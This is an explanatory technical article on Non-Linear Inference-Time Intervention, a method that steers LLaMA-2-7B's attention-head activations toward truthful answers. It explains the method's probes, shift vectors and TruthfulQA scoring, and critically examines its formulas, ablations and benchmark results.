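# Non-Linear Inference-Time Intervention (NL-ITI): steering a language model toward truthful answers

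## Inference-Time Intervention and how truthfulness is scored

Non-Linear Inference-Time Intervention (NL-ITI) is a method for getting more truthful answers from a language model without retraining it. Hoscilowicz and colleagues at Samsung R&D Institute Poland, Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw built it by changing two steps of an earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). NL-ITI picks which parts of the model to adjust with a small neural network instead of ITI's linear classifier. It then computes the adjustment by averaging over several tokens instead of using only one. They posted the paper, *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, on 27 March 2024 and a revised version on 6 June, and the Interspeech 2024 conference accepted it. The two versions differ in some of their formulas and claims.

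The rest of NL-ITI comes from ITI, which Li, Patel and colleagues presented in *Inference-Time Intervention* (NeurIPS 2023). ITI works inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long vector of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head gathers information from the preceding tokens and outputs a short vector, its activation, which the layer adds back into the token's long vector. Meta's LLaMA-7B, the main model in the 2023 experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all, and each activation has 128 numbers.

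A probe is a small classifier that takes such activations as input. Researchers train it on answers labeled true or false, then test it on answers it has not seen. A high score means that the activations at that head carry information correlated with truth, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

ITI starts from the finding that a linear probe on the best attention head in LLaMA-7B could separate true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, even though the model itself often wrote false answers to the same sort of question. Li and colleagues took this as a hint that language models "may have an internal representation of the likelihood of something being true". But the probe could also have been picking up some feature of tone or phrasing that true answers happen to share, so the researchers changed the activations to see whether the answers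 changed too.

### From labelled answers to a shift vector

The procedure has six steps.

1. Join each question to each of its reference answers, and label the pairs true or false. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. IBM's open-source toolkit *AI Steerability 360* (2026) includes a re-implementation, and there 797 questions yielded 2,539 true pairs and 3,252 false ones.
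2. Run every pair through the model and record each head's activation at the last token, where the head can draw on the whole question and answer.
3. Train one linear probe per head. It multiplies the 128 numbers by 128 learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true.
4. Rank the heads by probe accuracy on pairs held out from training, and keep the top K. For LLaMA-7B, K is 48, a little under 5% of the heads. In IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* notebook the best head reached 79.7% and the tenth-best 76.2%.
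5. For each selected head, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones. This difference is the mass mean shift. Scale it to length one and call it θ.
6. While the model generates an answer, add a multiple of θ to each selected head's activation, at every token.

In symbols, the output of one attention layer becomes

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ(zₕ + α·σₕ·θₕ)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and x′ is the vector after the attention step. The sum runs over the heads h in that layer, zₕ is the activation of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that converts this shorter vector back to the length of x. The intervention shifts the activation in the direction θₕ. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θₕ, so heads that normally vary more in that direction get a larger shift. α is a single strength setting for all the heads. Heads outside the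 top K get no shift.

The intervention adds very little computation because α·σₕ·θₕ doesn't depend on the prompt. Since Qₕ is a matrix, Qₕ(zₕ + α·σₕ·θₕ) equals Qₕzₕ + α·Qₕσₕθₕ, and the second term is the same for every token. An engineer can therefore compute α·Σₕ Qₕσₕθₕ once per layer and store it as a constant bias, which in LLaMA-7B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Adding it takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with the 16.8 million multiplications that the layer's output matrix already requires. Kenneth Li, posting on Hugging Face as likenneth, released *honest llama2 chat 7B*, a LLaMA-2 model with the intervention built into its weights in this way.

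The cheapness has a price. A constant cannot respond to the question, so the model gets the same push whether it was about to write a falsehood or a perfectly good answer. (A bias stored permanently in the weights also acts on the tokens of the prompt, unlike a shift that someone switches on only for the answer.)

The push is also large. Since θ has length one, the default of α = 15 for LLaMA-7B moves each selected activation by 15 of its own standard deviations. Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and tuned α to manage it. They used cross-entropy (CE) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) on ordinary text to measure how much the intervention disturbed the model in general.

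CE and KL describe the model's next-token predictions, not the truth of its answers. CE is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69; if the intervention cuts p to 0.25, the contribution rises to 1.39. A higher CE means worse prediction. KL compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the intervention. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over those tokens, where p is now a token's original probability and q is its new one. If the original model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens and the adjusted model splits it 80 to 20, KL is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the probabilities don't change, KL is zero. KL can change when CE doesn't, because CE uses only the probability of the token that came next.

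### Written answers, and what ITI gained on them

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception. They span 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans wanted to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because its training text makes them likely. They wrote 437 of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, then added 380 similar questions without testing them first.

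The main task is to write an answer of about a sentence. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful but useless. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. Human raters scored the answers at first, but Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate them, and it agreed with the human verdicts on truth 90–96% of the time. Later work has used other judges, such as the Qwen model in *TRACESTEER* (2026), so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

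True*Info is the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative, so the "No comment" model scores 100% × 0% = 0. This product equals the share of answers that are both true and informative only when truth and informativeness are statistically independent. The best model in the 2021 tests, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged honesty, gave true answers 58% of the time, answers both true and informative 21% of the time, and answers false and informative 42% of the time. So 63% of its answers were informative, and the product is 37%, far above 21%. The gap arises because the model's true answers were much more likely than its false ones to be uninformative.

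The 2023 experiments in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used True*Info to compare different choices of θ on LLaMA-7B:

| Direction of the shift | True*Info (%) | Gain over baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.5 | – |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.7 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 4.3 |
| Mass mean shift | 42.3 | 11.8 |

The random direction, used as a control, had almost no effect, so the gain does not come from merely perturbing the selected heads. The probe's own weights also fell far behind, which is more surprising. They define the direction that best separates true from false at that head, so one might expect it to be the best direction for the intervention too.

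A toy case shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, unrelated to each other. True answers average 4 higher than false ones on the first number, which has a variance of 16, and 1 higher on the second, which has a variance of 0.25. The mass mean shift is (4, 1), which points mostly along the first number. A linear classifier on bell-shaped data divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.25, 4), almost entirely along the second. This works well for classification because the second number separates true answers from false ones more clearly. But pushing a false answer's activation in that direction barely changes the first number, so the activation remains well short of those of true answers.

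*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also supports this choice of direction. In its tests, where GPT-4 graded free-form answers, vectors based on the difference of means did best on most datasets and came second to a classifier's direction on the others. The tests applied the vector to the token's long vector at a single layer, so they don't support ITI's way of choosing heads.

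Li and colleagues also tested whether the gain extended beyond TruthfulQA. With the same settings, LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, rose from 35.71% to 40.16%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, they reported a rise in truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. These results are from 2023, on small models of that time, and other groups that have since rerun ITI have had mixed results.

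### Scoring by multiple choice

Judging written answers is slow, and TruthfulQA has a quicker alternative that uses the reference answers. The tester computes how probable each listed answer is as a continuation of the question, one at a time. The model writes nothing and, as TruthfulQA's own authors explain in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the original procedure never shows it the options together. (Many people now do show all the options at once, which is a different test.)

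This gives two scores, MC1 and MC2. For MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the score is the share of questions on which the model gives the true answer the highest probability. MC2 uses a longer list that may hold several true answers. Its score is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total for all the listed answers, averaged over questions.

Take an invented question, "What is inside a camel's hump?", and suppose an intervention changes the probabilities like this:

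| Listed answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A camel's hump holds fat. (true) | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Fatty tissue, which the camel uses for energy. (true) | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| A camel's hump holds water. (false) | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| A camel's hump holds spare blood. (false) | 0.006 | 0.008 |

MC1 allows only one true answer, so it leaves out the second. Before the intervention, the model gives water a higher probability than fat (0.024 to 0.020) and scores 0. Afterwards, it gives fat the higher probability (0.025 to 0.022) and scores 1. MC2 does not change, since (0.020 + 0.010)/0.060 before the intervention and (0.025 + 0.005)/0.060 after it both equal 50%.

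When the model writes its own answer, it can produce sentences other than the four listed, and these hold 94% of the probability. TruthfulQA's standard procedure generates an answer by taking the most probable token at each step. If the most probable opening is still "Camels" after the intervention, and the most probable continuation is still "store water in their humps", the model writes the same falsehood as before, so True*Info does not improve even though MC1 does.

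Conversely, an intervention that makes a model open with "There is no evidence that" might improve its written answers a good deal without changing how the model ranks the listed answers. In the results of *Inference-Time Intervention*, multiple-choice accuracy and True*Info moved separately. This matters for NL-ITI because *NL-ITI* reports tests on multiple-choice benchmarks.

Even multiple-choice scores depend on how an answer's probability is converted into a score. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. *TRACESTEER* adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities without adjusting for length, while IBM divides the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose a false answer of two tokens has a total of −3 and a true answer of six tokens has a total of −6. The false answer scores higher if we compare totals,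 but the true answer scores higher if we compare averages, which are −1.5 and −1.0. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared free writing with four ways of scoring listed options and found that the choice of method affects the result. MC1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed the same way.

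## How NL-ITI chooses heads and computes the shift

NL-ITI keeps ITI's sequence of steps but changes the probe, the probe's input and the shift vector:

| | ITI | NL-ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Logistic regression | Network with one hidden layer |
| Input to the probe | Activation at the last token | Average over the last τ tokens |
| Shift vector | Average for true answers minus average for false ones, at the last token | The same difference, averaged over the last ρ tokens |
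| Change to the running model | Constant vector at each selected head | Constant vector at each selected head |

NL-ITI uses its nonlinear network only to rank the heads, and the intervention itself is as linear as ITI's. After the ranking, an engineer can discard all 1,024 probes and fold the shift vectors into the layers' biases, as with ITI.

### A probe with a hidden layer

In place of ITI's single weighted sum, NL-ITI uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. Written out in standard notation, the MLP probe is

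p(true) = sigmoid(w₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

Here z is the activation. Each row of the matrix W₁ computes a different weighted sum of its 128 numbers, and b₁ adds a constant to each sum. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Then w₂ and b₂ combine the remaining numbers into one score, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The ReLU allows the boundary between true and false to bend, because without it the two stages would reduce to a single weighted sum and the probe would be linear. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models for interpretability gives the same formula without the sigmoid, and notes the drawback that an MLP's transformation is opaque, whereas a linear probe yields a clear direction.

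The June version of *NL-ITI* instead gives the probe as MLP(⟨θ, x⟩). The angle brackets denote a dot product, so taken literally, the formula would reduce the whole activation to a single number before the network processed it. Such a probe could only classify activations by thresholds along one direction. The notation is probably left over from the linear probe, sigmoid(⟨θ, x⟩), with "sigmoid" replaced by "MLP".

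One hidden layer worked best, and larger networks did worse. Hoscilowicz and colleagues blame overfitting, on the grounds that they had only about 800 samples. That figure is close to the number of questions in TruthfulQA (817), but the probes train on question–answer pairs, and the March version lists 2,915 pairs in one fold and 2,967 in the other. (A fold is one half of the data. The experimenters train on one half, test on the other, then swap.)

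Overfitting is still a reasonable explanation. About seven pairs share each question, so the 2,915 pairs provide less independent evidence than 2,915 unrelated pairs would. Even a modest MLP also has many more parameters to fit than a linear probe. With 64 hidden units, for example, it would have 8,321, compared with 129 for logistic regression.

### Averaging over the last tokens

The input to NL-ITI's probe is the average activation over the last τ tokens:

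z̄ = (z_T + z_{T−1} + … + z_{T−τ+1}) / τ

where T is the position of the last token. Setting τ = 1 gives ITI's choice, the last token alone.

Averaging can help because an activation reflects many things besides truth, including the token at that position. It can also hurt because activations at earlier tokens are based on less of the answer. For example, "A camel's hump holds water" becomes false only at "water", so a head's activation at "holds" cannot reflect the falsehood.

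Suppose that, at the last token, true and false answers differ by 4 on average along some direction, with a standard deviation of 2, so they are separated by 2 standard deviations. If the second-last token has the same difference and its noise is independent, averaging the two tokens keeps the difference at 4 but cuts the standard deviation to 1.41, so the separation grows to 2.83. If the second-last token carries no information about truth, averaging cuts the difference to 2 and the separation falls to 1.41. The best τ therefore depends on how early in an answer its truth or falsehood becomes apparent, which varies between datasets.

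Averaging over more tokens also takes more memory during preparation. For LLaMA-2-7B, each extra token position adds 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 numbers per pair, or about 3.1 gigabytes for the 5,882 pairs in the two folds at four bytes per number. Hoscilowicz and colleagues name memory in their code instructions as the main limit on how many tokens a user can collect.

### The shift vector in two versions

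To compute the shift vector for each selected head, NL-ITI averages the head's activation over the last ρ tokens of each answer, then takes the difference between the averages for true and false answers. The released code sets the number of tokens separately for probing and for intervention, so NL-ITI can rank heads using one span of the answer and compute their shift vectors from another.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues call this part "multi-token intervention". In NL-ITI's formulas, ρ determines how many tokens are used to compute the vector, not how many receive it. *Inference-Time Intervention* already repeats the shift at every next-token prediction, though the name "multi-token intervention" could suggest that ITI adjusts only one token.

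Implementations of ITI differ on which tokens receive the shift. One release described in *honest llama*, ITI's code repository, applies the shift at every decoding step but not to the prompt. IBM's toolkit lets users apply it to all tokens, those after the prompt, the last few, or those from a chosen position onward. This choice can also affect multiple-choice scores, because shifting the question's tokens as well as the answer's changes the context in which the model computes each answer's probability.

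The two versions of the paper have different equations for the vector, and neither gives the mass mean shift in general. The June equation averages the activations of all pairs, with no sign to distinguish true from false. Swapping every label would leave the vector unchanged, so it can't point from false answers to true ones. The accompanying text describes the shift as a difference of means, so the missing sign is probably a notation error.

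The March equation has the sign. It multiplies each activation by +1 for a true answer or −1 for a false one, then averages over all pairs. If a share t of the pairs is true, the result is

t·μ_true − (1 − t)·μ_false = ½·d + (2t − 1)·m

where μ_true and μ_false are the two averages, d is their difference (the mass mean shift) and m is the point midway between them. When t is one half, the second term vanishes and the result is half the mass mean shift. The factor of one half is harmless, since scaling the vector to length one removes it.

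But TruthfulQA is not balanced. It averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so t is about 0.44 and the result is 0.5·d − 0.12·m. The extra term can be large because m contains everything that true and false answers have in common.

Suppose that true answers average (10, 1) at some head and false ones average (10, −1). The mass mean shift is (0, 2), which changes only the second number. The March equation gives 0.44 × (10, 1) − 0.56 × (10, −1) = (−1.2, 1), which points 50 degrees away from the mass mean shift. After scaling to length one, this vector lowers the first number, which is unrelated to truth, more than it raises the second.

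The March equation may also be shorthand for a difference of means, but anyone who reimplements NL-ITI should still average the activations for true and false answers separately and then subtract. Subtracting the overall average from every activation before applying the signs would also work, because the result, 2t(1 − t)·d or about 0.49·d, points in the right direction.

### High accuracy without a useful shift

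Even with the correct formula, the way NL-ITI chooses heads doesn't fit well with the way it computes the shift. The MLP probe can select a head because of a nonlinear pattern in its activations, but the shift vector uses only a difference between averages.

Suppose a head's activation has just two numbers, with true answers at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups. If a linear probe gave both true points a positive score, its constant term would have to be positive, because the weighted parts cancel when the two scores are added, leaving twice the constant. By the same argument, the constant would have to be negative for both false points to score negative.

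An MLP with two hidden units has no trouble. If a and b are the two numbers, the score

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

is 1 for both true points and −1 for both false ones. The sigmoid converts these to probabilities of 73% and 27%. The probe is right every time, and the head goes to the top of the ranking.

The true points and the false points both average to (0, 0). The difference between the averages is zero, so the selected head receives no shift. No other constant vector would work either. For example, adding (0, 2) moves the false point (1, −1) onto the true point (1, 1), but it also moves the true point (−1, −1) onto the false point (−1, 1).

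With real data, the outcome could be slightly worse than no shift. Two averages computed from a few thousand answers are never exactly equal, so a tiny difference in an arbitrary direction would remain. ITI scales every difference to length one, which would turn this noise into a full-strength shift.

A linear probe largely avoids the problem. For two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread in every direction, the best linear probe's accuracy depends only on the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Accuracy is 84% at a distance of two and falls to chance, 50%, at zero. So a head that ranks high in ITI usually has a substantial mass mean shift.

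Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how far ITI depends on this link. They applied ITI to 16 heads in Alpaca-7B, comparing the heads picked by linear probes with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The heads picked by probes gave much higher True*Info (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Wang and Veitch point out that the ranking and the shift both come from statistics of the same activations. Intervening on a head with low probe accuracy may therefore fail only because its shift vector is very noisy.

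They then replaced the mass mean shift with an edit trained to make true answers more probable and false ones less probable. Training edits on random heads often worked as well as training them on the heads chosen by the probes, and about as well as training them on all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full training run, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

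The result suggests that ranking heads by linear-probe accuracy mostly finds the places where a mass mean shift works, rather than the places that control truthfulness. An MLP probe loosens exactly that connection. How much this costs depends on how many heads owe their place in the top K to curvature. An MLP can also represent a flat boundary, so heads with well-separated averages should still score well, and the two rankings may overlap a great deal. (In Wang and Veitch's tests the heads from the probes did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores even with trained edits, which is relevant to NL-ITI because its authors report multiple-choice tests.)

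### What a strong probe measures

Hoscilowicz and colleagues justify the stronger probe with an argument from Pimentel and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that a weak probe underestimates how much information an activation holds about a property. Researchers who want to estimate that information should therefore use the most accurate probe they can find. On this view, if a linear probe scores 60% on a head where an MLP scores 80%, the linear probe fails to decode some of the information there. Hoscilowicz and colleagues also cite their own finding that the first six layers of the model contain information about truth.

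Hewitt and Liang had objected in 2019 that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. They checked for this with control tasks, giving each word a random label and training probes to predict it. A language model cannot have encoded these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised each word's label. MLP probes did well on these tasks and linear probes did much worse, so Hewitt and Liang considered a high score from a linear probe better evidence about the model.

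Ranking heads on held-out answers, as ITI does, prevents a probe from raising a head's score by memorising individual answers. But a probe can also compute the label from simpler features. Suppose that in the four-point example the first number is 1 when the question describes something real and −1 when it repeats a myth, and the second is 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The true answers are then "yes" to something real and "no" to a myth. Neither number alone indicates truth, but the MLP probe can compute it by combining them, so the head gets a high score for a computation done by the probe.

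This still counts as information about truth by Pimentel and colleagues' standard, which is fair because later layers of the model might combine the two numbers in the same way. But the standard is poorly suited to choosing where to intervene. The text of the question and answer contains at least as much information about the label as any activation computed from it, but that doesn't make the raw text the best place to add a vector.

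The finding about the first six layers might mean that they contain an early representation of truth, or that they contain features of wording that an MLP can combine to guess truth well. A suitable control for NL-ITI would train the same probes on a label that depends on combinations of wording but is unrelated to truth. If the early layers scored equally well on that label, their accuracy on truth would be weak evidence that they represent it.

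### Ranking heads by accuracy

More recent work has questioned choosing heads by probe accuracy, even with linear probes. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran ITI on instruction-following tasks, such as making Qwen3-8B write in lowercase or end every answer with "Hope this helps!". Each probe had to tell prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. This was so easy that between 643 and 745 of the model's 1,152 heads, depending on the task, scored 100% on the 40 validation examples. ITI needed 48 heads, so the way the software broke ties determined which ones it used.

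For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect scores, yet ITI never produced the ending. This failure can't be blamed on head selection alone, because none of the other internal steering methods produced it either. The average over all five tasks is more informative. ITI left the model at 3.2%, the same as without steering, while adding a simple difference of means to a whole layer reached 38% and asking for the behaviour in the prompt reached 95.6%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes exploited superficial cues, such as the wording of the instruction, but they did not identify which.

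TruthfulQA is a harder test for probes. The best heads there score around 80%, so many heads are unlikely to tie at 100%, but scores can still be close. In IBM's run, the ten best heads were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. With 600 held-out pairs, the standard error of a 78% score is about 1.7 points, so the ranking will partly depend on chance.

An MLP probe could make this worse. If its extra flexibility raises the scores of many mediocre heads, their scores move closer to those of the best heads. MLP training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can put different heads just above the cutoff. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights avoids this because it has only one solution.

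Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, also found high linear-probe accuracy spread across many heads and layers. They explain that a probe ranks heads by how well they detect a property, but steering depends on how strongly they write it into the model's output. Their method, LocUS, starts from a list of words associated with the property, such as insults for toxicity. It then measures how much of each head's output it can rebuild from the directions that make the model produce those words. It keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average.

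Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with ITI on toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy in three models, using the same number of heads for both. LocUS did better in eight of the nine combinations. On deepseek-7b, ITI raised the toxicity rate from 24.1% to 33.2%, while LocUS cut it to 2.6%.

LocUS also restricts the direction of the shift, so the full comparison mixes two changes. But Tallini and colleagues also tested the new head selection alone, and it scored higher than ITI in seven of the nine combinations. Its stronger intervention explains some of this advantage. The selection-only variant disturbed the model far more than ITI did on Mistral-7B's sentiment test, where perplexity (e raised to the power of CE) stayed at 6.8 under ITI and rose to 11.2 under the variant.

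LocUS works only for properties that show up in the choice of words. A false answer can use the same vocabulary as a true one, so LocUS can't readily replace NL-ITI's ranking. The distinction between detecting and writing still applies to NL-ITI, because an MLP detects better than a linear probe, but better detection does not make a head's output more influential.

Cai and colleagues suggest intervening on heads and choosing them by the results on held-out examples. This would directly measure the effect that matters, but it would take more computation. One pass of the answers through the model supplies the activations for every probe, while testing LLaMA-2-7B's heads one at a time would take 1,024 evaluation runs and still not show how the heads behave in combination.

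## What the authors measured

Hoscilowicz and colleagues tested NL-ITI on one model, LLaMA-2-7B, using only multiple-choice questions. The results table in *NL-ITI* lists the chat version, which Meta trained further for conversation, but the text gives only the plain name. The chat version is the better starting point for reproducing the results, because that kind of training can raise TruthfulQA scores by itself. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, for example, LLaMA-7B chose the true answer on 25.7% of questions, compared with 33.3% for Vicuna, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

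The experimenters used few-shot prompting and two-fold cross-validation, which kept them from testing a vector on the questions used to compute it. But both halves came from the same benchmark, so any phrasing common to its true answers could also raise the score.

The NL-ITI evaluation did not include answers that the model wrote itself, where the gain could be much smaller than the large multiple-choice gain, or larger. When Li and colleagues computed ITI's vectors from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, True*Info, which scores written answers, rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, while multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

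### The headline scores

These are the MC1 scores on TruthfulQA, with the approximate number of correct answers that each implies:

| Method | MC1 (%) | Correct out of 817 | Gain over the plain model (percentage points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, no intervention | 33.54 | 274 | – | – |
| ITI | 36.35 | 297 | 2.81 | 8% |
| Truth Forest | 39.30 | 321 | 5.76 | 17% |
| NL-ITI | 50.19 | 410 | 16.65 | 50% |

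Truth Forest, another extension of ITI, trains several probes on each head, with their directions at right angles to one another, and uses them together to steer the model. It also draws activations from a wider range of positions in the text than ITI, which uses only the last token.

NL-ITI scores 13.84 percentage points higher than ITI on MC1, a relative gain of 38%. In the June abstract, Hoscilowicz and colleagues instead claim "over 16% relative MC1 metric improvement" over ITI. The 16 matches NL-ITI's gain over the plain model, which is 16.65 percentage points and is absolute rather than relative. The March abstract had "around 14%" over ITI, which is right if read as percentage points.

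In the June abstract, the authors also claim a 10% relative improvement over Truth Forest. The difference in the table is 10.89 percentage points, or a 28% relative improvement, so they again seem to have labelled percentage points as a relative gain. Both mistakes make NL-ITI's gains look smaller than they are in the table.

ITI's gain of 2.81 points on LLaMA-2-7B is in keeping with earlier results, so NL-ITI's large lead doesn't appear to come from an unusually weak baseline. In the 2023 experiments with two-fold cross-validation, ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3.1 points on LLaMA-7B, 4.1 on Alpaca and 5.6 on Vicuna. When Li and colleagues added ITI to few-shot prompting on LLaMA-7B, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 32.5%. Even if ITI had gained 5.6 points on LLaMA-2-7B, as it did on Vicuna, NL-ITI would still have been 11 points ahead.

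The lead is also too large to be explained by which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Its standard error grows with the number of questions that only one of the two methods gets right. It would be at most 3.2 points, if the methods never got the same question right, and NL-ITI's lead is more than four times that.

### What each change contributed

Hoscilowicz and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. NL-ITI's score fell to 42.96% without the optimized probe and to 40.75% without averaging over several tokens. If removing both changes amounts to ITI, the four MC1 scores fit in a square:

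| | Last token only | Average over several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ITI's probe | 36.35 | 42.96 |
| NL-ITI's probe | 40.75 | 50.19 |

Averaging adds 6.6 points with ITI's probe and 9.4 with NL-ITI's non-linear probe. The non-linear probe adds 4.4 points without averaging and 7.2 with it. Averaging appears to contribute more than the non-linear probe that gives the method its name. Together the two changes add 13.8 points, more than the 11.0-point sum of their separate gains, so they seem to work better in combination.

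Both variants help, but it is less certain which helps more. Their scores, 42.96 and 40.75, differ by 2.2 points, or about 18 of the 817 questions. If the variants disagreed on 100 questions, the standard error would be 1.2 points, more than half the difference.

An MLP probe risked favouring heads whose shift vectors are nearly useless, but the 4.4-point gain suggests that this didn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit, at least on multiple choice.

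The variant with the new probe and no averaging had a high KL of 1.40. This means the intervention cut the probability of tokens drawn from the original model's predictions by a factor of about four on average (the geometric mean, e^1.40). ITI with the mass mean shift had a KL of 0.27 on LLaMA-7B in 2023, a factor of 1.3. On Vicuna, its KL was 1.41 and CE rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so perplexity doubled.

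The variant's lower score in the ablation might reflect worse shift vectors, or a push so strong that the model misranked some answers it would otherwise have ranked correctly. A cleaner ablation would adjust α until every variant had the same KL, then compare their scores.

### Choosing the number of tokens

Hoscilowicz and colleagues measured MC1 for different combinations of τ and ρ. The score was highest when the shift vector came from the last six tokens (ρ = 6) and the probe's input from the last four (τ = 4).

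It is plausible that the vector should need more tokens than the probe. The vector acts on every token of an answer, so one computed from several positions may suit the earlier tokens better, whereas the probe gains little from tokens that come before a falsehood becomes apparent. The grid can't confirm this explanation, and the best cell might be different for a dataset with longer answers. (The example commands in the Hoscilowicz code instructions use two tokens for both steps, so a user who copies them won't be running the best setting. Separate files hold the exact commands for the published tables.)

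The headline score of 50.19% comes from that best cell, and the grid uses the same questions as the final evaluation. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this problem, because the experimenters still chose τ and ρ based on the model's performance on all the questions.

The code has the same weakness for K and α, because its tuning option runs many combinations of the two on the evaluation half. According to the repository, the published results "were collected with hyperparameter tuning". A stricter procedure would set aside part of the training half, choose all four settings there, and run the evaluation half once. Li and colleagues came closer to this in 2023, when they chose K and α from experiments on 81 questions, 10% of the benchmark. However, their later cross-validation covered the whole benchmark, including those questions.

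Selecting the best-scoring setting could have inflated the MC1 score. The standard error of an MC1 score on 817 questions is about 1.7 points. If an experimenter tried 100 equally good settings with independent errors, the highest score would be about 2.5 standard errors, or 4.3 points, too high. With 1,000 settings, it would be about 5.5 points too high.

The errors are far from independent, because every setting is tested on the same questions and neighbouring settings produce similar vectors, so the true inflation is probably smaller. ITI's score may also have benefited from tuning, which would offset some of the inflation. NL-ITI's real advantage on this test may well be a few points below 13.8, but selection is unlikely to explain the entire advantage.

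### Results on other benchmarks

If the shift vectors capture truth in general, they should also help with questions that don't involve popular misconceptions. Hoscilowicz and colleagues tested this on MMLU, ARC (school science questions), and OpenBookQA (questions that require combining an elementary science fact with everyday knowledge). They called the results outside TruthfulQA "encouraging".

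On MMLU, the plain model scored 38.48%, ITI 38.55% and NL-ITI 40.31%. NL-ITI's gain of 1.83 points was about a ninth of its gain on TruthfulQA. ITI gained only 0.07 points, although it had gained more than four points on MMLU with the older LLaMA-7B.

MMLU includes a large test split and a smaller validation split meant for choosing settings. The March version of the paper mentions optimizing hyperparameters on the validation split, which has 1,531 questions in *mmlu*, the copy of the benchmark that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) distributes. If the overall scores also come from that split, NL-ITI answered about 28 more questions correctly than the plain model, and ITI about one more.

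A net gain of 28 is hard to tell from chance. It exceeds two standard errors only if NL-ITI changed the correctness of fewer than about 200 answers, counting those that went from right to wrong. Tuning on the same questions would make the evidence weaker still. With 200 changed answers, the best of ten useless settings would be expected to gain about 1.4 points by luck. On the other hand, ITI gained almost nothing, which counts against luck as the explanation if the authors tuned it just as thoroughly. (NL-ITI has two more settings to tune, so its search was probably wider.)

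The KL values also suggest that the settings changed from one benchmark to the next. *Inference-Time Intervention* measured KL on Open Web Text, a collection of ordinary web pages. On a fixed text, KL depends only on the intervention, so the same vectors with the same K and α should give the same KL whether the model is then tested on ARC or MMLU. In *NL-ITI*, KL differs by dataset, so the authors must have used different interventions unless they measured KL on a different text each time. TruthfulQA's two folds produce two sets of vectors, which could account for a small difference in that row, but the simplest explanation for the other differences is that the authors tuned the settings for each benchmark.

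This makes the results less informative about transfer. They indicate how well the vectors can do on a new benchmark once someone has found good settings, which requires labelled questions from that benchmark. A person using the model for real questions usually won't have such labels, and can't choose a new α for each topic.

ITI's own transfer test was stricter because Li and colleagues kept the directions and hyperparameters from TruthfulQA, without tuning them for the new datasets, and didn't adjust the prompts. Besides MMLU, they used Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and TriviaQA, which contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Each question came with one true answer, and GPT-4 supplied a plausible false one. Accuracy rose modestly, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

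### Gains in single subjects

The March abstract highlighted a gain of around 18% over the plain model in business ethics, one part of MMLU. Business ethics has 100 test questions but only 11 validation questions, according to TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a catalogue entry that lists the size of every MMLU split. The March result fits 5 correct answers out of 11 for the plain model (45.5%) and 7 for NL-ITI (63.6%), a difference of 18.2 percentage points. If so, the whole gain comes from two questions and is weak evidence of transfer.

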